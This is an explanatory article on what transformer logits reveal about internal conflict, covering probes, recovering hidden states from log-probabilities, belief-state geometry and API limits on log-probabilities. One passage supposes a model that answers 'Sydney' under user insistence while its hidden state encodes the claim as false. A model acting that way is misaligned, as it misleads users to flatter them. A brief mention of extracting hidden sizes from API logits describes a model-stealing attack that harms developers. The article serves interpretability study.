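# What output logits reveal about conflict inside a transformer, and what they miss

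## What are logits, and what would count as a conflict inside a transformer?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a score, called a logit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of similar layers repeatedly updates a vector of numbers for each position in the text. The model computes its logits only at the end of the stack, from one of those vectors. People often treat the logits, or the probabilities calculated from them, as a measure of how sure the model is. It is less clear whether logits can show that parts of the computation supported different answers, or that the model encoded something that its answer contradicts. "Conflict" refers to such patterns in the computation and does not imply that the model experiences anything.

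### From the prompt to the next token

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are the words, word pieces or symbols that the model takes as input and produces as output. Each token has its own row in an embedding matrix, and that row is the starting vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for close study, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. In Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

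Every layer has two components. Self-attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can come to hold something about "France" and "capital". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write its output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

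where the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each reads a normalised copy of it and adds its own output to the original:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$ (the hidden state, also called the residual stream), $a^{l}$ is what attention added, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP added. Because the hidden state is a running sum, two components can add large, opposite contributions that mostly cancel, and we can't detect this from the total alone.

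The hidden state at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next token. It first goes through the final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero), and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

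Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the offset and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Next comes the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised hidden state gives the logits, $\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$. In GPT-2 this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257, and in Llama 3 8B it turns 4,096 into 128,256. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

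$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Finally, the system picks a token, usually by either sampling according to these probabilities or taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). The system then adds that token to the prompt and runs the whole computation again to pick the next one. The output text contains only the chosen tokens, so the other candidates' scores are lost unless someone saves them.

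A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose that their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so values closer to zero mean more likely tokens. It equals the logit minus a constant that all tokens share at that step, here 2.41. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would therefore give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a difference of 1 makes one token about 2.72 times as likely as the other. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order.

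Two summary numbers recur in work on model confidence. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and the example has about 0.83 nats. The lowest possible value is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the highest for three tokens is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, when all are equally likely. The margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens, which is 1 in logits here and about 0.42 in probability. Both entropy and margin can to some extent measure confidence. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on question-answering tasks, the probability a model gives its answer generally matches its chance of being right.

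### Three things called conflict

Papers on language models use "conflict", or a similar term, for at least three different situations, and evidence that establishes one may be irrelevant to the others.

A **knowledge conflict** arises when two sources, usually the model's training and a passage in the prompt, support different answers. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama 3 8B a question without a passage and recorded its answer as the remembered one. They then asked the question again with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. At every layer, they took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, and tried to tell from it which kind of passage the model had read.

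Their instrument was a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal numbers. Theirs was a logistic regression:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a list of learned weights, one per entry of $x$, and $\sigma$ now stands for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $W$ on labelled examples without changing the language model. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no".

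In the first layers the probe's accuracy was no better than chance. It rose above chance around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, and declined slightly from there to the last layer. So the hidden state differs between the two kinds of prompt well before the model answers. But the two groups differ in their passages as well as in whether the passage agrees with the model's memory. A passage with a false answer in it may simply read oddly, and a probe could pick up that oddness even if no clash took place.

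A stricter demonstration would need to show that the model gives one answer from memory and a different one from the passage, and that both sources influence the same prediction. One way to test this is to remove the passage's influence partway through the computation and see whether the logit of the remembered answer rises.

In the second situation, the hidden state encodes something that the output contradicts. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user insists on it. To show a contradiction, a researcher could train a probe on unrelated statements with known truth values and apply it while the model is writing "Sydney". If the probe still classifies the claim as false, the state and the output disagree. The probe has to work on topics absent from its training data, since otherwise it may have learned something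 about the topics and nothing about truth. The plain question is needed to rule out an ordinary mistake, where the model would answer "Sydney" even without the user's insistence. The logits need not look unusual, since "Sydney" could have a probability of 0.99.

The third situation is **alternation in written reasoning**. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in that text a model may settle on one answer, object to it and move to another. To find out whether the probabilities of the candidate answers shifted along with the text, one can cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer at once, and compare those probabilities. This kind of conflict extends over hundreds or thousands of next-token predictions, whereas a knowledge conflict can occur within one. A model could therefore write "the answer is 12" and later "no, 15" while assigning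 a probability near 1 to every token it writes.

### Why conflict differs from uncertainty

High entropy is not a reliable mark of conflict, because the logits in the (2, 1, 0) example can arise with or without it. When the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, each component's contribution to the hidden state adds separately to the logits. Suppose that in one model a single component supplies all of (2, 1, 0). In another model, one component contributes (5, −2, 0) and a second contributes (−3, 3, 0). Alone, the first would give token A a probability of 99%, and the second would give token B 95%. Added together, they also produce (2, 1, 0).

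The two models have identical probabilities, and therefore the same entropy and margin, so no statistic computed from that one set of logits could tell them apart. The same can happen with a yes-or-no question. A model with no relevant knowledge may split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" because the form of the question rules out other words, and a model with strong evidence for both answers may produce the same split. In both cases the entropy is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.

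Entropy can also be low when components conflict. If the first component had contributed (9, −2, 0), the total would be (6, 1, 0), token A would have a probability of 99%, and the entropy would be under 0.06 nats. The second component's contribution would still favour token B as strongly as before, but the first component's would outweigh it. Entropy can be high without any disagreement about the answer, for example when a model could begin the same reply with "Paris", "The" or "It".

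The full list of probabilities can sometimes help distinguish ignorance from conflict when the entropy alone cannot. Stolfo and colleagues report that when models are highly uncertain, their predictions move towards the overall frequencies of tokens in text, so common tokens become likely whatever the prompt. Two well-supported answers would more naturally produce two separate peaks. But this difference only helps when the question leaves many possible answers open, and two peaks could also come from a model that has narrowed the answer to two candidates without strong evidence for either.

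### Information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses

Probes examine hidden states rather than logits, but their results are also inconclusive. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to distinguish labelled groups of hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read, but later layers may still ignore it. A hidden state with 4,096 entries holds a great deal of information about the prompt, including much that has no effect on the next token. If a linear probe fails, the model may still store the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

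The experiment on Llama 3 8B shows how easily evidence for one claim can be taken as evidence for the other. Zhao and colleagues trained another probe, on the contradictory prompts only, to predict whether the model would give the remembered answer or the passage's answer. Its performance rose until layer 16, slightly later than the peak for detecting the conflict. They take this to suggest that the model decides which source to use after it has registered the conflict. That may be right, but the peaks would come in the same order if the information at layer 14 played no part in the choice and something else drove the result at layer 16.

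To show that a model uses some information, one has to change it and see whether the output changes. Stolfo and colleagues do this for single neurons in the last layer's MLP. They replace a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar{n}_i$ over a sample of text, which alters the last hidden state to

$$x' = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction in which that neuron writes. They then compute the logits again and measure how much the model's prediction error has changed. The same logic applies to a direction that a probe has found: remove it or reverse it, run the remaining layers, and compare the answers. Even this evidence needs care, because a large enough change can push the hidden state somewhere it would never go by itself, and the output may shift for that reason alone. Still, an effect on the output is evidence of a kind that a probe's AUROC, however high,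 cannot supply.

### Who can see what

All of this requires access to a model's internals. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and record every hidden state and logit. They can also intervene between layers or use the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state. The experiments on GPT-2 and Llama were possible because OpenAI and Meta had released the weights.

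Commercial interfaces never expose hidden states in ordinary use, and at most they return the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens, called top-k log-probabilities. With k = 2, the three-token example would yield −0.41 and −1.41. The user could work out that the logit margin is 1 and that 9% of the probability is on other tokens, but not how that 9% is divided. The entropy is 0.83 nats if it is all on one token and about 1.45 nats if a thousand tokens share it equally.

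OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, though support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot get log-probabilities from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but developers can request log-probabilities only by switching off the written reasoning. Anyone studying alternation would want the reasoning and its scores together. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists log-probabilities as an optional addition to the output text, while the reasoning tokens are available in encrypted form.

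Google has also reduced access to log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. In 2025 it published *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to obtaining log-probabilities from Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Later a developer reported, in a forum thread titled *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with an error. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but the newer models did not. Someone replied that this was the intended behaviour for all 3.X models, though nothing identifies that person as a Google employee. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also had an entry for the log-probabilities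 of output tokens, which is missing from the current version.

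## How much of the hidden state can be recovered from the logits?

OpenAI's interface can return 20 log-probabilities for a position, which are a very small part of what the model computes there. Someone with the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary could calculate the normalised last hidden state, apart from rounding error. Any conflict visible in that state is therefore also present in the full set of logits, though perhaps in a form that no simple statistic picks up. A conflict absent from the full set must lie in an earlier layer or at another position in the text.

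### Why the logits fill so few dimensions

Let $z$ be the normalised last hidden state, $d$ the number of entries in it (the hidden width), and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The logit of token $i$ is the product of $z$ with that token's row $w_i$ of the unembedding matrix:

$$\ell_i = w_i \cdot z$$

In Llama 3 8B, all 128,256 logits therefore come from the same 4,096 numbers, the entries of $z$. Every logit vector is a sum of the unembedding matrix's 4,096 columns, weighted by those entries. Whatever the prompt, the logits stay within the space those columns span, which has at most 4,096 dimensions.

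Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, illustrate this with a toy model whose hidden state is a single number and whose vocabulary has three tokens. Its three logits could in principle be any point in three-dimensional space, but they always fall on one line. The same restriction applies to probabilities, even though softmax looks as if it would bend the line into a curve. Subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability undoes the bending:

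$$\mathrm{clr}(p)_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_j$$

The constant that softmax introduced cancels. The result is the logits minus their own average, which is still a linear function of $z$.

The restriction is easy to see in real models. Finlayson and colleagues collected next-token distributions from several open models in the Pythia family, with hidden widths between 512 and 1,024. For each model, they put the distributions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the collection spreads in each independent direction. The values dropped sharply at exactly the hidden width, falling almost to zero. They didn't reach zero because computers store numbers with limited precision.

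The same test works on a model whose width is secret. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650 in a test on nearly 6,000 distributions. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would have inflated the count. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) presents an attack that uses the same fact to find the hidden width from logit vectors alone.

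### Solving for the last hidden state

The same constant disappears when we subtract one log-probability from another. With token $r$ as the reference,

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot z$$

Each token other than $r$ gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown entries of $z$, so $d$ such tokens give as many equations as unknowns. Nazir and colleagues prove that the differences for any $d$ tokens equal the hidden state multiplied by a $d \times d$ matrix. If that matrix is invertible, $d+1$ log-probabilities are enough to recover the state.

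A model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows how this works. Suppose that $z = (1, 2)$.

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | −1.44 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | −2.44 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | −3.44 |

We use D as the reference. A's log-probability is 3 higher than D's, and their rows differ by (1, 1), so $z_1 + z_2 = 3$. B's is 2 higher than D's, and their rows differ by (0, 1), so $z_2 = 2$ and therefore $z_1 = 1$. These three log-probabilities determine the whole hidden state, so we can predict the fourth. C's row differs from D's by (1, 0), so C's log-probability must be 1 higher than D's, which it is.

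Someone who doesn't have the unembedding matrix can still calculate the differences 3 and 2. These give the hidden state in unfamiliar coordinates, because an unknown 2 × 2 matrix has mixed its entries. This hardly matters for training a probe, which learns its weights from examples and can do so in any coordinates.

Softmax would completely erase any movement of $z$ that raised all the logits by the same amount. A movement that barely changed any logit would survive in exact arithmetic but could be lost to rounding. The choice of tokens also matters. Nazir and colleagues got better results from $d + 100$ random tokens than from the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ have nearly dependent rows, which give nearly redundant equations.

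They also checked that the shortened vector loses little in practice. They trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the first model's next-token distribution. With the Llama 2 base model and a single generation step, an earlier method that reads the log-probabilities of the full vocabulary recovered 26.6% of the prompts exactly. Their method, which reads about as many numbers as the hidden state has entries, recovered 27.0%.

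The toy model also shows that computing many logits from few numbers limits which probability distributions a model can produce. In its unembedding matrix, the rows of A and D add up to the same vector as the rows of B and C. So for every hidden state, $\ell_A + \ell_D = \ell_B + \ell_C$, and therefore $p_A\,p_D = p_B\,p_C$. This model can never put half of its probability on B, half on C and almost none on the other two. If B and C were the competing answers to a question, the logits could not properly express the competition, even if earlier layers represented it clearly.

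A real hidden state has thousands of entries, so this restriction probably matters little for the top few answers. Basri and Jacobs show that, for reasonable values of $k$, it does not limit the probabilities a model can give to its $k$ most likely tokens. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that some lower-ranked tokens can be impossible to rank first, because their rows lie inside the region surrounded by other tokens' rows.

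### A probe on all the logits can match a probe on the last state

A linear probe, such as the one that Zhao and colleagues used, depends on its inputs only through a weighted sum. Any weighted sum of the entries of $z$ can be rewritten as a weighted sum of log-probabilities, because each entry of $z$ is itself a weighted sum of their differences:

$$u \cdot z = \sum_i c_i \log p_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i c_i = 0$$

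In the toy model, let the probe's score be $3z_1 - z_2$, which equals 1. The same score in terms of log-probabilities is

$$3\log p_A - 4\log p_B + \log p_D = -1.32 + 5.76 - 3.44 = 1.00$$

The weights 3, −4 and 1 add up to zero, which is what removes the unknown constant. The translation also works in the other direction, since a weighted sum of logits is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$. A linear probe on the full logit vector and a linear probe on the normalised last hidden state can therefore draw exactly the same distinctions. (A probe on log-probabilities has slightly more to work with, because the constant that softmax subtracts is a nonlinear function of $z$.)

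This only guarantees that suitable weights exist for a probe on the logits. With 128,256 logits as inputs, a researcher who has a few thousand labelled prompts may not find those weights, and the usual penalties on large weights affect this probe differently from one trained on the hidden state. The remedy is to solve for the hidden state from the logits first and train the probe on that.

Precision is the other practical limit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of several commercial models' logits from twenty log-probabilities returned by a single request. They searched for a constant that, added to the log-probabilities, turned all of them into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format with about eight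 significant binary digits. Near a logit of 20, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so two hidden states whose exact logits for a token differ by less than that may give the same rounded logit. Much of this rounding error averages out when logits for the whole vocabulary are available, because there are then many more equations than unknowns, but it does not average out with only $d+1$ tokens.

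Rounding and fitting rarely explain the whole gap when a paper reports that a probe on hidden states does much better than one on logits. The hidden-state probe may use an earlier layer, or a position other than the one that produced the logits. The logit probe may use only the top $k$ tokens, or a single number such as the entropy. The final normalisation also discards the length of the hidden state, so a probe on the state before that step has a little extra information.

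Truncation alone can account for a very large gap between the information in the hidden state and the information in the reported log-probabilities. The top 20 log-probabilities give 19 equations, while a hidden state the size of Llama 3 8B's has 4,096 unknowns. Every other token must have a lower logit than the twentieth, but this constrains the hidden state only loosely. The 20 tokens also vary between prompts, so the 19 measurements do too, which makes them awkward inputs for a probe.

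The probe that Zhao and colleagues trained to detect contradictory passages was only slightly less accurate at the last layer than at its best layer. Most of what it detected was therefore still in the state from which the model computed its logits, so a linear probe on the full logit vector should have been able to detect it too. Entropy or the top-two margin might not have, because each reduces the state's 4,096 numbers to one.

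### Two situations with the same next token and different futures

Some information never needs to reach the last hidden state, because at each position the model only has to predict the next token. What it has read may also be relevant to much later tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial languages they could analyse completely.

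Each of their languages comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between a few hidden states and writes a token at each move. A reader sees only the tokens and has to infer the machine's current state. The ideal reader keeps a probability for each state, a list called a belief state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each token:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

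Here $\eta$ is the old belief, and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of writing token $x$ while moving from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Their simplest example is a machine that writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Suppose the reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees two tokens.

| Tokens seen | What the ideal reader believes | Next token | Token after that |
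|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random bit is due | 0 or 1, 50% each | Always 0 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is due, 50% each | 0 or 1, 50% each | 1 if the next token is 0, random if it is 1 |

The next-token probabilities are the same in both rows, so an ideal model's log-probabilities would be too, with an entropy of $\ln 2$. But the split is even for different reasons. After "0, 1" the reader knows which state the machine is in, and the next bit is random. After "1, 0" the machine could be in either of two states, one that must emit 0 next and one that must emit 1. This resembles the difference between ordinary uncertainty and conflict, but even the full set of logits at that step doesn't reveal it.

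Shai and colleagues tested transformers on more complicated languages. In the Random–Random–XOR process, or RRXOR, the machine writes two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader of this language can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token probabilities. For instance, a reader who knows that the first random bit has just appeared will consider 0 and 1 equally likely next, whichever value the first bit had. But the reader must remember that value to predict the third bit.

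They trained a small transformer on this language and then fitted a linear regression from its hidden states to the ideal belief for each input. The regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. It worked only when they joined the hidden states of all the layers into one vector. To check that the regression had found more than next-token predictions, they measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the transformer's representation. These distances closely matched those between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched those between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

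A second process, Mess3, makes a good comparison because its next-token predictions preserve the differences between beliefs. For Mess3, the regression recovered the belief states from the final layer, both before and after the final normalisation. The regression failed when Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so its success was not an artefact of fitting a shape to many numbers.

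The design of a transformer explains the difference. Attention at later positions uses the states that went into each layer at earlier positions, while only the final normalisation and unembedding use the state that comes out of the last layer. Training therefore encourages the model to keep the first random bit somewhere in the earlier layers, where later positions can retrieve it, but does not encourage it to keep the bit in the last state.

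### How strict the limit is in real models

The argument from identical log-probabilities applies strictly only to an ideal predictor. In a trained transformer, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the probability of such a collision is zero for randomly initialised weights and stays zero during training by gradient descent.

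The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions, and the smallest distances were far above the collision threshold of one millionth.

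This theorem does not contradict the RRXOR result, because the difference between two last states can be small or arranged in a way that a linear probe can't use. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt exactly from hidden states, but their algorithm uses the states at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, and they leave an efficient method for it to future work. They also note that quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, can make different prompts produce the same state. So the logits may contain traces of a distinction that doesn't affect the next token, but it would be unwise to count on finding them.

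Looking at more than one step is more dependable. In the machine that writes 0, 1 and a random bit, the histories "0, 1" and "1, 0" give identical log-probabilities for the next token. If a 0 is added to both, the next token is certain to be 0 after "0, 1, 0" and certain to be 1 after "1, 0, 0".

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) generalizes this idea to longer sequences. It reports low-rank structure in logits collected over sequences of tokens, without inspecting the model's weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that, as a result, each history has a short vector from which one can linearly calculate the logits needed to sample the tokens after it. Because this vector covers later tokens as well as the next one, it can distinguish histories that lead to the same next-token prediction.

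The prompt-recovery experiments of Nazir and colleagues suggest that later generation steps also add a good deal of information in ordinary text. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 24.3% of hidden prompts exactly from one step, and 51.1% when they trained the second model on 32 steps and gave it 64. Part of the gain arises because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write. Still, in one example the word "felt" in the prompt became recoverable only after several steps, even though the model had not written "felt" itself.

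It is not known how much ordinary language resembles RRXOR. Shai and colleagues experimented with languages that had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without storing beliefs in a linear form. A linear probe would miss the beliefs in such a model.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. He had a language model, Gemma 2 2B, write ordinary-looking documents while he pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text alone and tried to read the active direction from the new model's hidden states.

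The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49 against the ideal reader's beliefs and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader, which had full knowledge of how Jerpelea had produced the text. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of to a neighbour, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the directions and little from tracking their order. All eight directions change the next-token probabilities, so this experiment does not test whether a natural-language model keeps distinctions that don't affect its next token.

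### What a few dozen logits contain

Probing studies seldom use the full vocabulary, so it matters how much information the logits for a small part of it contain. In the most thorough test, *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) used three vision-language models, which take an image along with a text prompt: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-1.6 7B. They showed each model an image, asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word", and recorded the hidden states and logits behind the first token of its answer. The answer carries one bit of information, and they wanted to know how much else about the image the hidden states and logits contained.

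Fedzechkina and colleagues sampled 2,400 computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR collection and made noisy and blurred copies of them. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres or cylinders, which come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. For every object, the researchers wrote a question whose correct answer was yes, and they added an equal number of questions about absent objects. They repeated the experiment with photographs from MSCOCO, asking about 80 everyday categories such as cats and bicycles. For the "no" questions, they chose the absent category that most often appears alongside the one in the picture.

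They trained linear probes to predict facts about the image from several kinds of input. The first was the hidden state at each layer, for which they report the result from the best layer. The second was the logits of the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ ranging from 2 (in practice "yes" and "no") to 15 times the number of layers in the model. They defined the top tokens as those whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data, so that the probe saw the same tokens for every question. The third was the logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer, which they computed with the tuned lens, a learned translation of each layer's hidden state into logits.

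The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR show how quickly the recoverable information increases with the number of logits. "Target" means the object in the question, and "background" means all other objects.

| Input to the probe | Target colour | Background colour | Background shape | Background material | Background size | Error in background object count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance or baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
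| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Two logits | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.37 |

A probe given two logits does barely better than chance at identifying the target's colour, but one given 30 to 40 does almost as well as a probe on the hidden state. This makes sense because a linear probe requires only seven directions to separate eight colours, and a few dozen logits provide a few dozen measurements of the hidden state.

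Some of the colour information presumably came from the question, since "Is there a blue sphere?" names the colour. To check for this, Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the attributes mentioned in the question from those that were not. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes more accurately, but also predicted the unmentioned ones well. For example, when the question asked about a blue cylinder, the logits also contained information about the cylinder's size.

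The logits also held some information about background objects, which have no bearing on the answer. The pattern was similar in the other two models. For background colour, two logits were at or barely above chance. Using as many logits as the model has layers gave an accuracy of 0.72 for LLaVA and 0.62 for Llama, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 from hidden states. For the material of background objects, accuracy from hidden states did not exceed 0.59 in any of the three models, so Fedzechkina and colleagues are too generous in describing the hidden-state results as near the ceiling for all aspects of the scene except the target's position.

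The score of 0.50 for background size, against 0.74 from the hidden state, shows that these 30 to 40 tokens are poor measurements of size, not that the logits have lost it. A linear probe can read anything in the logits of the full vocabulary that it can read in the last layer, although the study never tried this. The 0.74 comes from the best layer, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the last layer was usually about as good.

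Adding more tokens eventually made the probes worse. With five times as many logits as layers, accuracy on background colour for Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 0.58, and with 15 times as many it was back at chance. Extra inputs cannot remove information, since a probe can always give them a weight of zero, so the decline must come from overfitting, in which the probe learns chance patterns in its training examples. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that a larger dataset might prevent some of it. A poor result from a probe trained on a large slice of the vocabulary may therefore reflect overfitting rather than missing information.

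To imitate a commercial interface, they also kept only the 20 highest logits for each question and set all the others to the lowest of those 20. Accuracy on the target's colour fell from 0.84 to between 0.37 and 0.48. That is still three to four times the chance rate, but truncation alone removed much of the information.

The probes also need labelled examples. With twice as many logits as layers, they began to beat chance after about 100 questions and improved little after about 5,000. Someone with access to 20 log-probabilities per question could collect 5,000 examples, but would need to know the right answer to each question.

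Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the final logits with the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, which gives some idea of what the last step loses. The tuned lens gives two scores per layer, so they used the same total number of final logits. The two inputs were about equally informative about the target. For the background of the Qwen3-VL-8B scenes, they were close on colour (0.64 from the layers and 0.65 from the final logits), but the layers gave a much better count of the objects, with an average error of 0.94 against 1.34.

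### Two cautions about the Apple results

The study's CLEVR results don't support its claim that two logits, "yes" and "no", are enough to predict image noise with high accuracy. The probe's mean squared error for the noise level was 0.78, compared with 1.00 for a baseline that ignores the logits. The probe named the type of noise correctly 37% of the time, and guessing among the three types would be correct 33% of the time.

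Noise affects the answers, since the models switched from "yes" to "no" as it increased. But Fedzechkina and colleagues trained the noise probes on both kinds of question together. A low score for "yes" could mean that noise had hidden the sphere or that the scene never contained one, and two numbers may not be enough to tell which.

A smaller experiment in the same study shows that different causes can produce nearly the same score. Fedzechkina and colleagues took about 1,000 pairs of an MSCOCO photograph and an object in it, and added noise either to the whole picture or only to the object. They then asked LLaVA whether the object was there. Without noise, the average probability of "yes" was 0.84. At a medium noise level, it was 0.47 when the whole picture was noisy and 0.46 when only the object was, even though the intact surroundings in the second condition could still suggest the object,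 for example a road around a blurred car. At a higher noise level, the averages were 0.09 and 0.35, respectively.

The other caution is that the study's probes looked for facts about an image, such as colour, size and the number of objects. None tried to detect whether a model had evidence for both answers, or whether its hidden state contradicted the answer it gave. Because the logits retain so much information that is irrelevant to the answer, a probe might well find signs of conflict in them. It would need training examples in which a conflict is known to exist, such as wrong answers to questions that the model can otherwise get right.

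## How does the size of the vocabulary change the reading?

Most studies of model confidence reduce the logits to a single number, usually the entropy. This number depends on how the model divides its probability between answers, but also on the size of the vocabulary and how the tokenizer splits words. Two models that divide their probability between the same two answers in the same proportion can therefore have different entropies.

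### An even contest has the same entropy in any vocabulary

The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens is $\ln V$, which is about 10.8 nats for GPT-2 (50,257 tokens) and about 12.5 nats for Google's Gemma 2 (roughly 256,000 tokens).

An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats in both models, because tokens with zero probability add nothing to the sum. Dividing the entropy by $\ln V$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but makes the same split score 13% lower in the model with the larger vocabulary (0.056 with 256,000 tokens, compared with 0.064 with 50,257). The divisor is the entropy when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which has little to do with a choice between two answers.

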